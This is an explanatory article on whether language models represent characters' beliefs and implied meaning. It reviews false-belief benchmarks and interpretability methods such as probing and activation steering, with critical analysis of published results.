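# Probing language models for representations of mental states and implied meaning

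## What would it mean for a language model to represent a mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to oneself and others. People use it to predict what someone will do and to work out what someone meant. Large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly by predicting text, yet they often answer correctly when a user asks what a character in a story believes. Researchers disagree about how they do this. A model might hold an internal record of the character's belief, separate from its record of the facts, or it might produce the right answer in some other way.

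The standard test is the false-belief task, a story in which something changes without a character's knowledge, followed by a question about what the character believes or will do. Psychologists devised it in the 1980s for young children, who develop a theory of mind between the ages of about four and six, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026).

One such story comes from BigToM, a test set that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's cappuccino. A coworker who did not hear the order then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version of the story but not in the false-belief version. The question is whether Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk or almond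 milk.

A model that overlooked the swap would still answer "oat milk" in the false-belief version, and would be right by accident. Gandhi and colleagues therefore credit a model with the false-belief version only if it also solves the true-belief one. They built 5,000 test items from 200 templates that each link what a character wants, sees, believes and does. The items can ask what Noor believes or what she will do next, or they can show her action and ask what she must have believed. GPT-4, tested in 2023 without examples, solved both versions 97% of the time for beliefs, 79% for actions and 40% for inferring a belief from an action. People also found inferring beliefs from actions hard, with 82% correct on the true-belief version and 72% on the false-belief one.

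A related skill is understanding what a speaker implies. Pragmatics is the study of how context and the speaker's intentions give an utterance meaning beyond its literal content. A teacher who says "some of the students passed" suggests that not all of them did. The sentence would still be true if everyone had passed, so the "not all" is an implicature, something the speaker conveys without saying it. A customer who asks Noor "can you make that with oat milk?" is literally asking about ability, but is indirectly requesting a drink made with oat milk.

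Irony more clearly involves the speaker's mental state. In a test item from *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), a satnav adds an hour to a journey and a passenger sighs, "Great, we'll be early." A reader has to decide whether the remark is literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. An ironic remark and a lie can use the same false sentence, but only the ironic speaker wants the listener to notice that it is false. Cognitive scientists still argue over how far pragmatics depends on theory of mind, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) note in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*.

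### How a transformer processes the story

Today's general-purpose language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, one common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations.

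Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Attention makes a vector depend on its context. For example, the vector for "bat" may begin with features of both sport and animals, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Late in Noor's story, the residual stream at the word "pitcher" can therefore hold any information that earlier layers moved there from "oat", "almond" and "does not see".

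After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. If the input is the false-belief version followed by "Noor believes that the pitcher contains", the model's answer is whichever of "oat" and "almond" gets the higher probability. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit real text. A model with only this training is a base model, and an instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions.

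No part of a language model is designed specifically to track Noor's beliefs. If a model tracks them, it learned to do so in training, perhaps because knowing what a character saw helps predict what the character does next. The tracking would have to be detectable in the model's activations, and researchers have four main tools for finding it.

### Four tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. To train their probes, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, appended a statement about the milk to each version of the Noor story, ran the text through a model and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. Each statement has two labels. The protagonist label marks whether the statement is true according to Noor, and the oracle label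 marks whether it is true according to someone who knows everything in the story.

| Version | Statement | Protagonist belief | Oracle belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | true | true |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | false | false |
| Noor does not see it | The pitcher contains almond milk | false | true |
| Noor does not see it | The pitcher contains oat milk | true | false |

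The labels come apart only when Noor misses the swap, so stories with true beliefs cannot show by themselves whether a model keeps her view separate from the facts. For one head with activation vector x, the probe computes

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here p is the estimated probability that the statement is true from the chosen point of view. The function σ maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. The probe learns only the weights w and the number b, which are chosen in training to minimise the cross-entropy loss. This loss penalises confident wrong answers most. Geometrically, training fits a flat boundary with "true for Noor" on one side and "false for Noor" on the other. If the probe succeeds on stories outside its training set, the activations contain information about Noor's belief in a simple form.

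A probe only reads, and the other three tools interfere with the model while it runs:

- Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations. If the model wrongly answers "almond" in the false-belief version, researchers can add a vector that should strengthen Noor's point of view and see whether the answer changes to "oat".
- Activation patching replaces some activations in one run with those from a run on a different input. Researchers could copy a head's output from the version where Noor sees the swap into the version where she does not. If the answer moves from "oat" to "almond", that output carries something that matters to the answer.
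- Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero. Suppose that, without a certain head, the model still reports correctly that the pitcher holds almond milk, but now says that Noor believes so too. The head was then needed for her belief and not for the milk.

### Why correct answers do not settle the matter

Hu and colleagues explain why it is useful to look inside a model even when it answers such questions well. People map an observed action to a mental state by some computation f, and a model maps the same action to an answer by some computation f′. One can ask whether f and f′ give the same output, or whether they are the same kind of computation. A good test score is direct evidence only on the first question.

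They draw a comparison with multiplication. A lookup table with enough entries gives the same products as a person who can multiply, but nobody would say that it multiplies as the person does. They also imagine a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in view. It would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to check whether an animal or child recognises its own reflection, without recognising anything. How people understand other minds is also unsettled. People may reason from something like a theory of how minds work, simulate others with their own decision-making, or read mental states from surface cues.

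A model can answer questions about false-belief stories correctly by using ordinary shortcuts. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. Companies may also have trained a model on published test items or similar ones.

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) looked for such shortcuts in GPT-3.5. The model had done well on a story about Sam and a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam cannot see inside the bag and reads the label, so she should expect chocolate. Ullman changed the story so that she should no longer expect it. GPT-3.5 still put 95% of its probability on Sam believing the bag held chocolate when the bag was transparent, 98% when she could not read, 97% when a trusted friend had told her about the popcorn,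 and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. The model did not fail on every prompt. With the transparent bag, it rated popcorn the more likely ending for a sentence about what Sam was delighted to find and loves eating.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. A system that answers a hundred easy multiplication questions and fails on 213 × 261 has probably not learned to multiply. The argument has some force, but a failure can have more than one cause. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-bag story step by step and concluded that models often miss the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Gandhi and colleagues found that adding one sentence, saying that the character can see through the container, reduced GPT-4's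 errors. Hu and colleagues point out that people also do worse on the altered stories, although their performance drops less than that of models. Failures on the transparent-bag story may therefore reflect a poor understanding of transparent containers as much as a poor understanding of minds. It is harder to explain failures this way in the story where Sam wrote the label herself.

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) searches for failures more systematically. Its program assembles stories from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact, and tracks who knows what. Some stories include a secret observer, or a witness who is distracted without the others noticing. A search algorithm extends the stories on which the model under test performs worst. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on one set of stories, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell to 0%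 on another.

Those are the lowest scores among 18 sets, each designed to be difficult for the model it tested. GPT-4o scored 77% on the easiest set. The low scores show that the models of 2024 could fail badly, but they don't measure how often users would have encountered such failures. Sclar and colleagues also found that the models struggled to track the physical state of the world, which is necessary for tracking beliefs about it.

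### What newer models can state, and what they can act on

Newer models largely pass the classic tests. One experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested for the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let one's own knowledge affect a judgement about what someone else thinks. In every condition, GPT-5 assigned about 100% probability to the container where the character should look and 0% to the one that actually held the object. GPT-4o was inconsistent, assigning the right container 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

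Harder tests now require models to use a belief without being asked to state it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories, such as one in which a can of crisps is mouldy inside and Mary carries it to the till. In a later version of the study, GPT-5 correctly judged whether the character was aware of the hidden fact in 98.5% of stories, but correctly predicted the character's behaviour, such as paying or reporting the mould, in only 64.4%. When asked whether it was reasonable to pay, it was right in 40.0%, which is worse than guessing. "Reasonable" could be judged from the character's standpoint or the reader's, but the behaviour question does not have this ambiguity.

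The step missing between inferring a mental state and using it to predict behaviour is often small. When Gu and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about a character's awareness back into the prompt, its score on predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. The model could produce the relevant fact but often did not apply it without the reminder.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) has models play a game in which characters come and go while objects move between containers. At the end, one character must name what a container holds. If that character is the player's teammate, the player should give up half a point to tell them the truth when their belief is outdated, and pass when it is still correct. Six models that had to answer without written reasoning correctly named what a teammate falsely believed 99.7% of the time. When they had to choose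 between telling and passing, the models in this comparison averaged 64.3%, where guessing gives 50%.

The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because many of the errors came from telling a teammate who was already right. Still, the rules were not the obstacle, since accuracy rose to 97.4% when Ackerman's prompt listed every player's state of knowledge. Among the models that could do the task, extra changes in who believed what lowered accuracy, while extra irrelevant events had no consistent effect. This suggests that these models really track beliefs, but with limited capacity. Models without reasoning were poor at noticing that their own information as players might be out of date.

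The best models were nearly perfect at all of these tasks when they reasoned in writing, because they could write down who had seen what and refer back to it. This matters when searching for hidden representations, since a model has to hold a belief in its activations if it answers immediately but can store it in the text if it reasons in writing.

Tests in simulated or visual settings give less clear results. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) placed models in a virtual household where each agent has private information and can send a limited number of messages. On the hard half of the tasks, none of seven models, including GPT-5.4, completed any task in all three attempts, though they averaged 45.0% on direct questions about what their partners knew. Success in all three attempts is a stricter measure than an average score, but the gap was still wide on single attempts, where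 Gemini-Pro scored 63.3% on the questions and 6.7% on the tasks. However, the hard half concentrates on the kinds of task that models fail. On the standard half the gap is inconsistent, and Gemini-Pro did better on the tasks (39.2% of attempts) than on the questions (27.5%).

*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) reports a similar split in 16 models that process both images and text. Instructing the models to reason at a given depth about a partner's beliefs did not reliably change how they coordinated. Models are not uniformly weak at acting, though. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and act to induce beliefs in others. On its false-belief tasks, human participants scored 0.18 higher on average than Claude Opus 4.1, and GPT-5 scored 0.43 higher than Claude Opus 4.1.

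### Three separate claims

The question "does a language model represent beliefs?" is too coarse, because a model can state a belief and then fail to use it. The question covers at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information can be decoded. If a probe can predict from the activations whether Noor believes a statement, in stories the probe was not trained on, then the activations contain some information about her belief. A successful probe does not show that the model uses that information.

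To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations that seem to encode Noor's belief. The model's answer about Noor should then change, while its answer about what is really in the pitcher should stay the same. An intervention that merely damaged the model's ability to follow the story would disrupt both answers.

The strongest claim is that the representation is about minds as such. Suppose Noor had stuck a label reading "oat milk" on the pitcher before the swap. The label would now be wrong in the same way as her belief, but a label has no mind. A model could handle both cases with one general mechanism that keeps outdated descriptions separate from present facts. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, weigh this possibility against circuitry specialised for other minds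 and against memorised story patterns. Evidence for the strongest claim would be a component that matters for Noor's belief, and for other characters' beliefs in quite different stories, but not for the label.

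## Can a character's beliefs be read from a model's activations, and changed there?

In some small models, a probe can detect from the activations whether a statement is true according to a character, but much less reliably than whether it is true in the story. Researchers have made such models answer more false-belief questions correctly by adding a vector to their activations. It is less clear whether the vector improves the model's handling of the character's belief, because part of the gain looks like a change in the model's default answer.

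### One probe for each attention head

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) began with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. For each of the 1,024 heads, they trained one probe on the oracle labels and another on the protagonist labels, using BigToM stories outside the benchmark's test set.

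Many heads predicted the oracle label accurately, and the ten best averaged 97 to 98% over 100 random splits of the data. On the protagonist label, most heads did no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers scored above 80% on validation stories. The ten best heads for this label averaged 76.5 to 78.3% over the 100 splits, and all ten were in the same layer, about a third of the way through the model. These averages are more reliable than the top score on a single split, which is partly due to luck when there are 1,024 heads to choose from.

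The oracle label is the easier of the two to predict. Something changes in every story, so for the oracle the statement about the new state is always true and the statement about the old state is always false. A probe can therefore get the oracle label right just by distinguishing the two statements. The wording alone may help, since the new state is often a bad one, such as crushed tomatoes, damaged coral or an oyster with no pearl. High oracle accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model represents an all-knowing point of view.

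The protagonist label depends on which state the statement describes and whether the character noticed the change. Seeing the swap reverses the label of both statements. If a head stored these two facts separately, along two independent directions, a flat boundary could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. Zhu and colleagues compared their ten best heads with this figure, and all ten exceeded it, by 1.5 to 3.3 points. So a few heads seem to hold slightly more about Noor's belief than the two separate facts. Probes with a hidden layer, which can draw curved boundaries, scored higher overall, which fits the idea that many heads hold both facts without combining them.

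Zhu and colleagues also trained a joint probe, which predicts both labels at once. It sorts each case into one of four classes, such as "true for the protagonist and false for the oracle":

p = softmax(W · x + b)

Here x is again the head's activation vector, W now holds one set of weights per class, and the softmax function turns the four resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Probes on the best heads reached 78 to 79% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The task is easier than it looks, because even if a head stores the two facts separately, each of the four combinations has its own corner of the activation space, and a linear probe with four outputs can tell the corners apart. The joint probe therefore shows that single heads carry the information a model would need to work out Noor's belief, but not that the heads have computed it.

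### Steering towards the character's view

To test whether these activations matter for the model's answers, Zhu and colleagues used inference-time intervention, a steering method that other researchers had developed to make models more truthful. For one layer, the formula is

x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕ [ Attₕ(Pₕ x) + α σₕ θₕ ]

The vector x is the residual stream before the layer's attention step, and x′ is the stream after it. For each head h, Pₕ maps the stream into the head's smaller space, Attₕ brings in information from other tokens, and Qₕ maps the result back. Steering adds only the last term to the unmodified model's computation. In that term, θₕ is a direction taken from the head's probe, σₕ is how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction, and α sets the strength. Zhu and colleagues steered only the heads with the most accurate probes, 16 of them in Mistral, and repeated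 the addition for every token the model generated.

They compared four directions on questions about what the character believes, in Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat. The last column gives the share of stories where the model answered both versions correctly.

| Model | Steering direction | True belief (%) | False belief (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
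| | Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| | Towards "true for the protagonist" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| | Away from "true for the oracle" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| | Towards "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| | Random | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| | Towards "true for the protagonist" | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| | Away from "true for the oracle" | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| | Towards "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

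Shifting Mistral's activations along the direction that best predicts the protagonist label alone had no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger oracle signal masked it. Even when a probe can read a belief from a direction, shifting activations along that direction may not change the model's answers.

Steering Mistral along the joint direction doubled its false-belief accuracy, lowered its true-belief accuracy by ten points, and raised its score on both together from 31% to 58%. The model's general abilities did not suffer. It scored 57.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, before steering and 57.7% after.

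### Better reasoning or a different default answer?

The joint direction pushes towards statements that are true for the character and false in reality. In Noor's story, that means "oat milk". The push is the same whether or not she saw the swap, so it could raise false-belief accuracy simply by making the model name the original state more often. The published scores allow a check, because they determine how many pairs of versions fall into each of four groups:

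| | Both right (%) | Only true belief right (%) | Only false belief right (%) | Neither right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unsteered | 31 | 64 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral, steered | 58 | 27 | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek, unsteered | 37 | 36 | 10 | 17 |
| DeepSeek, steered | 38 | 25 | 36 | 1 |

Steering raised DeepSeek's false-belief accuracy by 27 points, but the share of stories where it solved both versions rose by only one point, and steering along a random direction did slightly better. The third column changed most. For 36% of stories, the steered model was right only when the character had missed the change, as it would be if it always named the original state. Steering therefore mostly changed DeepSeek's default answer. The fall in the last column is an improvement, though it may only reflect fewer erratic or badly formatted answers.

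A new default answer alone cannot explain Mistral's result, since a model that always says "oat milk" gets exactly one version right. But the result could occur without better reasoning. Suppose Mistral gave "almond" a probability of 90% when Noor saw the swap and 60% when she did not. It would answer "almond" both times. A vector that lowered both probabilities by 25 points would make both answers correct while leaving the 30-point difference between the versions unchanged. On this reading, what Noor saw already influenced Mistral's output, but too weakly to overcome its tendency to name the actual milk.

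In some of the answers that steering corrected, Mistral had already inferred the character's belief but chosen the wrong letter for it. In one story, a cat crushes a cook's tomatoes. Before steering, Mistral correctly wrote that the cook believes they are ripe and perfect, but put the other option's letter in front. It made the same mistake in stories about a projector and a fisherman, so this kind of error accounts for at least three of the 33 false-belief answers that steering corrected.

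Default answers can also make a model look good on false-belief questions. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 192 versions of 12 stories about moved objects. Larger models did better than smaller ones when the character had missed the move, but worse when the character had seen it. Asking models to complete a sentence about where the character "thinks" the object is, rather than where the character "goes" to get it, also made them more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones.

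Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the imbalance between true and false beliefs in models' answers comes from how people ordinarily use "think". Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" often doubts that Bo went, and would otherwise say "knows". A model that has learned this pattern will tend to choose the place where the object is not. They steered models with a vector for "think" and identified this association as a cause of the models' answers. People show a similar effect, but the imbalance is much larger in models.

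For this reason, a gain on false-belief stories alone is weak evidence. *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2025) steered a newer model, Gemma-3-4B, and raised its accuracy on 1,000 false-belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Each question had two options, so the steered model still did worse than guessing. Steering corrected 217 answers, which means about 75 others went from right to wrong. Chulo and Joshi did not report results on true-belief stories.

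They also ran probes for 45 mental activities on the steered model. The probes for perceiving and valuing emotions became more active, and those for questioning became less active. They conclude that emotional understanding underlies success on the task. But they did not steer the emotion directions directly, so the change could be a side effect of the steering.

### Do the directions carry over to other tasks?

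A vector that worked on only one question format would be a poor candidate for a representation of belief. Zhu and colleagues therefore applied the joint directions from the belief task to two other BigToM tasks, predicting a character's action and inferring a belief from an action. Mistral's rate of answering both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly rose from 26% to 33% for predicting actions and from 16% to 22% for inferring beliefs. DeepSeek's rose from 31% to 37% for actions but fell from 29% to 28% for beliefs. Mistral showed the same trade-off again when inferring beliefs. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 22% to 38%, while its true-belief accuracy fell from 91% to 73%.

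The directions also helped on ToMi, a test with a different style of story, in which characters enter and leave rooms and move objects between containers. Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, and its accuracy on all ToMi questions from 66.0% to 67.9%. Heads whose activations predicted the labels well in BigToM also tended to do so in ToMi, with a correlation of 0.86.

To find which parts of a story affect the activations along these directions, Zhu and colleagues calculated how much a small change to each input token would alter those activations. The most influential passages described what the character wanted and first did, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character noticed it. A model needs these passages to work out the belief, but they also make up most of a BigToM story. The transfer results are stronger evidence because they suggest that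 the directions are not tied to one template, though they leave open whether what transfers is the character's belief or a preference for the original state.

### Larger models, further training and different prompts

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, examined how belief representations depend on model size and training, which cannot be learned from two instruction-tuned models of the same size. They compared six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and six Llama-2 models, with 7 to 70 billion. Both families included base models and "chat" versions with further training. They trained one probe per layer on the residual stream instead of one per attention head.

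Probes read oracle labels accurately from every model, reaching 95% even on the smallest Pythia. Their accuracy was high from the first layers, as one would expect if surface cues are enough. Protagonist labels became readable only in the middle layers, and accuracy depended on model size. Probes reached about 80% on Llama-2-13B and about 60% on Pythia-12B, which was trained on roughly a seventh as much text.

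Further training made a large difference to the smaller models. Probe accuracy on the protagonist's beliefs was up to 29 points higher in the chat version of Llama-2-7B than in its base model, and up to 26 points higher in the chat version of Pythia-6.9B. When the best layers of the Llama-2 models were compared, the chat version's lead shrank from 20.0 points at 7 billion parameters to 11.2 at 13 billion and 5.0 at 70 billion.

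*Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, compares this with findings that children's theory of mind develops through social communication, which chat training might partly imitate. This explanation is a guess, and chat training also teaches a model to answer questions about a text, which alone could make the relevant information easier to find at the last token.

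In the early layers, the probes' accuracy for the protagonist fell below chance. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the probes learned quirks of their training data. With fewer than ten training steps, probes on Llama-2-7B-chat stayed at chance. They report that Zhu and colleagues had the same problem and changed every accuracy below 50% to 50%. Overfitting normally leaves a classifier near chance, and accuracy well below chance means that the cues it learned predict the wrong answer in the test data. This can easily happen here, because the same statement is true for Noor in one version of the story and false in the other.

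As a check on whether the probes were merely memorising, Bortoletto and colleagues trained them on shuffled labels, and accuracy dropped to chance. This rules out memorisation but not surface cues that go with the real labels. They then repeated the probing with four changes to the prompt:

| Variation | Change to the prompt | Protagonist accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Ten meaningless tokens before the statement | Generally lower |
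| Misleading | An unrelated statement, such as "The water valve is closed", after the relevant one | Lower in every model |
| Time specification | "In the end" before the statement | Generally lower |
| Initial belief | A sentence in the story saying that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk | Higher |

Oracle accuracy hardly changed, falling only to about 95% with the misleading statement. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models represent the facts robustly but other people's beliefs in a brittle way.

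The four variations do not support this equally well. The probe reads the last token, which in the misleading version is part of the sentence about the water valve, so information about Noor has to carry over into an unrelated statement. The random tokens are a fairer test, because they change nothing in the story and come before the statement. The difference between the two labels also arises partly because a probe can get the oracle label from much simpler information. Still, if a model relied on a representation to follow Noor's belief, ten random tokens should not weaken it.

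### Steering without probes

Bortoletto and colleagues also tried a second steering method, contrastive activation addition, which needs no probes. It starts from prompts that each have a good and a bad completion. For Noor's false-belief story, the good completion is "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk" and the bad one says "almond milk". The steering vector for layer l is the average difference between the activations for the two:

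vₗ = (1 / |D|) · Σ [ aₗ(p, c⁺) − aₗ(p, c⁻) ]

D is the set of |D| examples, p is a prompt, c⁺ and c⁻ are its good and bad completions, and aₗ is the residual stream at layer l. Averaging should cancel whatever is specific to each story. The researchers then multiply the vector by a strength α and add it at every token after the prompt. For Llama-2-70B, this method requires 80 vectors, one per layer, whereas inference-time intervention requires 5,120 probes.

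The next table shows the share of stories that selected models answered correctly in both versions. Each cell gives the score without steering, then with inference-time intervention, then with contrastive activation addition. In all three columns, the contrastive vectors came from the belief task.

| Model | Belief (%) | Action (%) | Belief from action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44, 44, 54 | 44, 54, 54 | 44, 54, 54 |
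| Llama-2-7B-chat | 55, 57, 57 | 37, 37, 53 | 55, 57, 57 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 47, 59, 91 | 38, 47, 54 | 31, 48, 87 |
| Llama-2-70B | 78, 78, 95 | 48, 50, 73 | 32, 37, 83 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 56, 59, 89 | 52, 52, 60 | 52, 54, 80 |

Llama-2-13B-chat improved the most, rising from 31% to 87% at inferring a belief from an action. It could not have reached that score just by changing its default answer, because it has to give different answers to the two versions of a story. The gains on actions were smaller in these larger models.

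The vector's meaning is less certain. Bortoletto and colleagues describe it as the direction for taking another agent's perspective. In the version of the method that Chulo and Joshi used, half of the training stories involve true beliefs, and the good completion for those stories names the new state. Averaged over both kinds of story, good completions differ from bad ones in being correct. A vector built this way may therefore represent correct answers to this kind of question as much as anyone's perspective.

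### Models that score 44 on everything

The results for Llama-2-7B look odd. Without steering, it scored 44% on true beliefs, 44% on false beliefs and 44% on both together, in all three tasks. Three Pythia models, with 1, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, have the same nine scores. A model with these scores is right on both versions of 44% of the stories and wrong on both versions of the rest. Four models are unlikely to share this pattern if their answers depend on the content of the stories.

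The most likely explanation is that each model always chose the same letter. The questions offered two answers, (a) and (b). Suppose that (a) was correct in 44% of stories, and that each story's correct letter was the same in both versions. A model that always answered (a) would score 44 everywhere, and one that always answered (b) would score 56. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 56, 56 and 55 on two of the three tasks.

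If so, we can't learn anything about beliefs from these baselines or from some of the gains over them. Steering often moved the smaller models to exactly 54% on true beliefs, false beliefs and both together, which looks like another fixed pattern. Where Llama-2-7B's score on both together rises from 44% to 54%, the model may only have switched from one fixed pattern to another.

The steered scores also somewhat overstate what steering achieves, because the layer and strength differ from one score to the next. Llama-2-7B scored 66% on true beliefs when steered at layer 11, 71% on false beliefs at layer 31 and 54% on both at layer 0, so no single steered model achieved all three. Llama-2-13B-chat is again more convincing, since one setting gave 97% on true beliefs, 94% on false beliefs and 91% on both.

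Bortoletto and colleagues also report a control task, in which the event in the story does not affect the milk, and conclude that steering does no harm there. But the control scores and settings they list are identical to those for true-belief stories in all 12 models, probably because a column was duplicated, so they provide no separate evidence.

### Models that also process video

Experiments with video give broadly similar results. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, made short videos of two characters in a grid of rooms, where a closed door blocks a character's view. They probed two models with about seven billion parameters, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. Probes could read the protagonist's belief from many attention heads from the middle layers onwards, and from more heads than in Mistral. However, the probes' training examples paired the right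 belief with the right viewpoint, so a probe could succeed partly by recognising the viewpoint.

Steering raised the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly from 0.8% to 22.0% for LLaVA-Next-Video and from 23.6% to 31.2% for Qwen2-VL. Guessing independently on each version would give 25%. Default answers were common here too. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o without steering, and it nearly always answered as if the door were closed, getting every false-belief question right but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones.

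*Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used real videos filmed from a person's own viewpoint. The attention heads that best separated right from wrong answers were in the middle layers. Steering raised accuracy on belief questions from 38.9% to 45.3% for LLaVA-Next-Video and from 35.6% to 42.0% for Qwen2.5-VL, while people score about 72%. The probes' task was to separate correct from incorrect answers, so their results do not show whether the models represent a person's belief separately from the facts.

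### How old the models are

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small and old by current standards. The Pythia and Llama-2 families and Mistral-7B all date from 2023. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the two models that Zhu and colleagues used "relatively small". Newer work has the same limitation. Sahin and colleagues, writing in November 2026, studied Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, both from 2024.

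These results come from older models and may not apply to newer ones. Mistral-7B answered only a third of false-belief questions correctly before steering, and its weak, easily disturbed signal for the protagonist's belief may help explain why it failed. A model that passes the classic tests almost perfectly, as GPT-5 does, might represent a character's belief much more clearly, or it might reach the right answers in a different way, and probes on Mistral or Llama-2 cannot show which.

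## What does a successful probe fail to show?

If a probe can predict Noor's belief from a model's activations, something in those activations correlates with her belief. The model may represent what she thinks, but the probe may instead have combined two simpler facts itself, relied on a regularity in how the test stories use words, or found information that the model never uses. Each of these possibilities needs its own check.

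### Four combinations, at most three right

The oracle label depends only on which milk the statement names, while the protagonist label depends on whether that milk matches what Noor saw. Suppose a model stores these two facts, the milk and what she saw, separately. Let s be 1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 if she doesn't, and let m be 1 for almond and −1 for oat. A linear probe computes a score, as + bm + c, and answers "true" if the score is positive. The last column shows what it needs to get all four protagonist labels right:

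| Does Noor see the swap? | Milk named in the statement | Protagonist label | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (s = 1) | Almond (m = 1) | true | a + b + c > 0 |
| Yes (s = 1) | Oat (m = −1) | false | a − b + c < 0 |
| No (s = −1) | Almond (m = 1) | false | −a + b + c < 0 |
| No (s = −1) | Oat (m = −1) | true | −a − b + c > 0 |

Adding the first and last rows gives 2c > 0, and adding the middle two gives 2c < 0. No number c satisfies both, so the probe gets at least one combination wrong. It can get the other three right. With a = b = 1 and c = −1, for example, the scores are 1, −1, −1 and −3, and only the last has the wrong sign. If the four combinations are equally common, the probe's accuracy can be at most 75%. Random noise in the activations does not raise this limit, provided the noise has the same distribution for all four combinations.

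A linear probe that scores clearly above 75% on new stories suggests that the model itself has combined the two facts. The product s × m is 1 when the statement is true for Noor and −1 when it is false, so a probe can read the label directly from it. The best heads in Mistral scored only a few points above 75%.

The product still isn't a concept of belief, because it only records whether two things match. A model could compute it with the crude rule that the milk named first is the right one if the story's last sentence contains "not", and the milk named second is the right one otherwise. This rule gets all four combinations right without referring to Noor, seeing or thinking.

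To exclude it, researchers need stories in which the rule doesn't match what the character believes. "Noor does not miss the swap" contains "not", although she knows about the almond milk. "Noor has her back turned during the swap" contains no "not", although she doesn't know. In each story, the rule gives the wrong label for both statements. A probe that relied entirely on the rule would score far below 50% on these stories, so the result would be easy to interpret.

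### Checking for surface cues

The word "not" is an example of a surface cue, a feature of the wording that correlates with the label. A common check for such cues is a bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that receives only the words in the text, without their order or any of the model's activations. If it predicts the label as well as the probe does, the probe's success is no evidence that the model encodes anything beyond which words the story contains.

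For the protagonist label, a linear bag-of-words baseline has the same 75% ceiling because it adds separate contributions from "not" and "almond". A probe on Noor's beliefs therefore has to beat 75%, not just the 50% expected from guessing. A baseline with a hidden layer is a stricter comparison because it can get all four combinations right if every story uses the same phrases.

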